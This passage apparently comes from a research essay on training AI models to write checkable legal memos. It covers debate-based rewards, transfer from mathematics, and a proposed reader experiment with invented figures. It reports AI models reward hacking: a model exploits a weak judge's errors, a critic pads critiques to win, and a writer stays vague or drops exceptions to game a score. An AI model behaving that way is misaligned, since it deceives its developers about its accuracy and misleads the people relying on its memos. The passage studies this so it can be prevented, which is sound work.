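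Criticism can also work as a training target without an answer key. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge, and used the known answers only to measure accuracy. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and rewards rose while accuracy fell. When the same model also played a critic, accuracy reached a higher peak and stayed there.

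| Training | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge sees the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge sees the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Rewards based on the known answers | 77.3% |

The stability matters more than the small gain at the peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy starts to fall and so doesn't know when to stop training.

The critic also exploited the judge's preference for long texts. In early trials its critiques grew longer and it won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues fixed this with limits of up to 150 words, but they acknowledge that a short limit can keep a critic from explaining a complicated objection. A critic can point out the one-year limit in 150 words, but may not have room to explain a conflict between two lines of cases.

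The writer can score well on this target by being vague. Almost no criticism can refute "The claim is arguably in time," so the developer should score only definite conclusions. If the same model writes and criticizes the memo, it may miss the one-year limit in both roles. The critic needs to do its own search of the law, and preferably should have different training.

On contested questions, surviving criticism may show only that an argument is persuasive. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports AI-judged debates on subjective questions, which had no agreed answers against which to measure accuracy. The models argued more persuasively for positions they already favored. If one model argues for both landlord and tenant, the winner may simply be the side it already favored.

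The choice of judge also matters, since a developer would probably use AI models as judges for most of the training. In the tests by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that may be due to chance. People would have to check samples of the verdicts throughout training.

### Transfer from subjects with known answers

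To find out whether training on checkable mathematics or programming carries over to law, a developer would plant the same errors in legal memos the model wrote before and after the training, then see whether readers catch more of them in the later memos. Transfer is therefore a training method, and developers still have to use one of the other targets to test whether it worked.

The evidence so far is weak. In tests by Roytburg and colleagues, more legible reasoning didn't help a small model catch more errors in law school admission puzzles. Elasky and colleagues describe transfer to subjects without automatic checks as a hypothesis that needs more work.

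A model that only rewrites arguments might transfer better than one that also has to solve the problem, because it doesn't need to know the law. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* supports this division by defining checkability separately from correctness. Under its definition, a model can get some problems wrong and still be checkable, as long as the verifier accepts its right answers and rejects its wrong ones. For law, checkability is a more realistic goal than requiring every memo to be right.

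A model trained to write checkable math solutions may also carry their format over to legal memos without making the memos checkable. In a mathematical proof, a reader can often check each step from the ones before it. A memo could imitate this with "Step 1: The parties negotiated. Step 2: The clock therefore stopped," but step 2 depends on a rule that the reader has to find in a case. Training on legal questions with definite answers, such as calculating deadlines from agreed rules, would probably carry over better than training on algebra.

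### Scoring two versions of the deposit memo

One test can combine planted errors and traceability. In this invented example, 100 tenants read the deposit memo rewritten in very short sentences, and another 100 read the structured version with links to the cited passages. Everyone has 15 minutes and may open the sources. Both versions contain the same four errors and ten sound claims.

| Measure | Short sentences | Structured, with links |
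|---|---|---|
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 4 | 9 |
| Caught the date error | 48% | 60% |
| Caught the false quotation | 20% | 70% |
| Caught the false account of *Hale v. Orme* | 8% | 50% |
| Caught the missing one-year limit | 4% | 20% |
| Average detection rate (*H*) | 20% | 50% |
| Sound claims wrongly flagged (*F*) | 10% | 12% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 0.44 | 1.17 |
| Average time to look up one source | 9 minutes | 2 minutes |

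A developer who rewarded the lower grade would choose the version with short sentences, but readers of the structured version catch two and a half times as many errors, with only slightly more false alarms. Look-up time explains much of the difference. At nine minutes per source, a tenant has time to check either the quotation or *Hale v. Orme*, but not both. At two minutes, the tenant can check both and look through the Act for exceptions.

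The average weights all four errors equally, although the missing limit does the most harm. Even in the better version, four out of five readers fail to catch that error. A developer should therefore give it more weight or report it separately.

### The missing experiment

With different invented numbers, the short sentences would do better. Real numbers are scarce, and Williams found no research on whether people without a lawyer can assess the quality of AI-written legal text. A suitable experiment would give lawyers and laypeople the same legal arguments in plain and dense wording, with and without links to the exact passages that support them.

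Specialists would first settle the answers to about 20 legal questions without seeing any memo, so that the wording couldn't influence them. A memo on each question would then come in four versions:

| | No links | Links to exact passages |
|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | Version A | Version B |
| Dense wording | Version C | Version D |

All four versions would make the same 20 claims, four of them flawed. Each person would read four memos on different questions, one in each version, with 15 minutes per memo and access to the same law library. The planted errors would rotate, so that a given claim would be flawed for some readers and sound for others, because a claim that looks suspicious even when it is sound could otherwise distort the results.

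The main outcome would be *d′*, with *c* also reported to show whether plain wording makes readers more trusting. Omissions need a separate score. The experimenter could ask each reader for the final answer, such as the last day the tenant could have sued, and count how many give the date that follows from the missing rule. Recording which sources readers open would also be useful, because the studies of simplified science measured only what people said they wanted to do.

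Readability can substitute for source support only if plain memos without links (version A) do about as well as dense memos with them (version D). "About as well" could mean a loss of no more than 0.2 in *d′*. For an unbiased reader, a fall from 1.2 to 1.0 reduces correct verdicts from 72.6% to 69.1%. If the difference between a reader's *d′* on the two versions has a standard deviation of 1.4, the number of readers needed in each group is:

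*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 1.4 / 0.2)² ≈ 384

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% error rate, and the 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of ruling out a larger loss if the versions are equally good. The standard deviation is a guess that a pilot study would have to check. About 400 lawyers and 400 laypeople would be a sensible target. This is ambitious, since Nielsen and colleagues had 206 law students and the trial Minnesota Law described had about 100. But each lawyer would read for only an hour, for a total of 400 lawyer-hours.

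Readability could stand in for verifiability if version A came within 0.2 of version D for both lawyers and laypeople, and if readers of A caught about as many false quotations and misdescribed cases as readers of D. Plain wording should also beat dense wording when neither has links, since A and D could match because links don't help. Memos with better readability scores should also have higher *d′*. If they don't, the benefit may come from features of plain writing that the score doesn't measure.

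If plain wording helped only with errors such as a wrong date, a developer would have a reason to use it but would still need links. If it mainly raised *c*, readers would accept more of everything, including errors.

Even if the first round succeeded completely, its results would apply only to plain memos that keep every claim. A second round should therefore use memos from a model trained to raise its readability score, because such a model may drop exceptions that a careful editor would keep.
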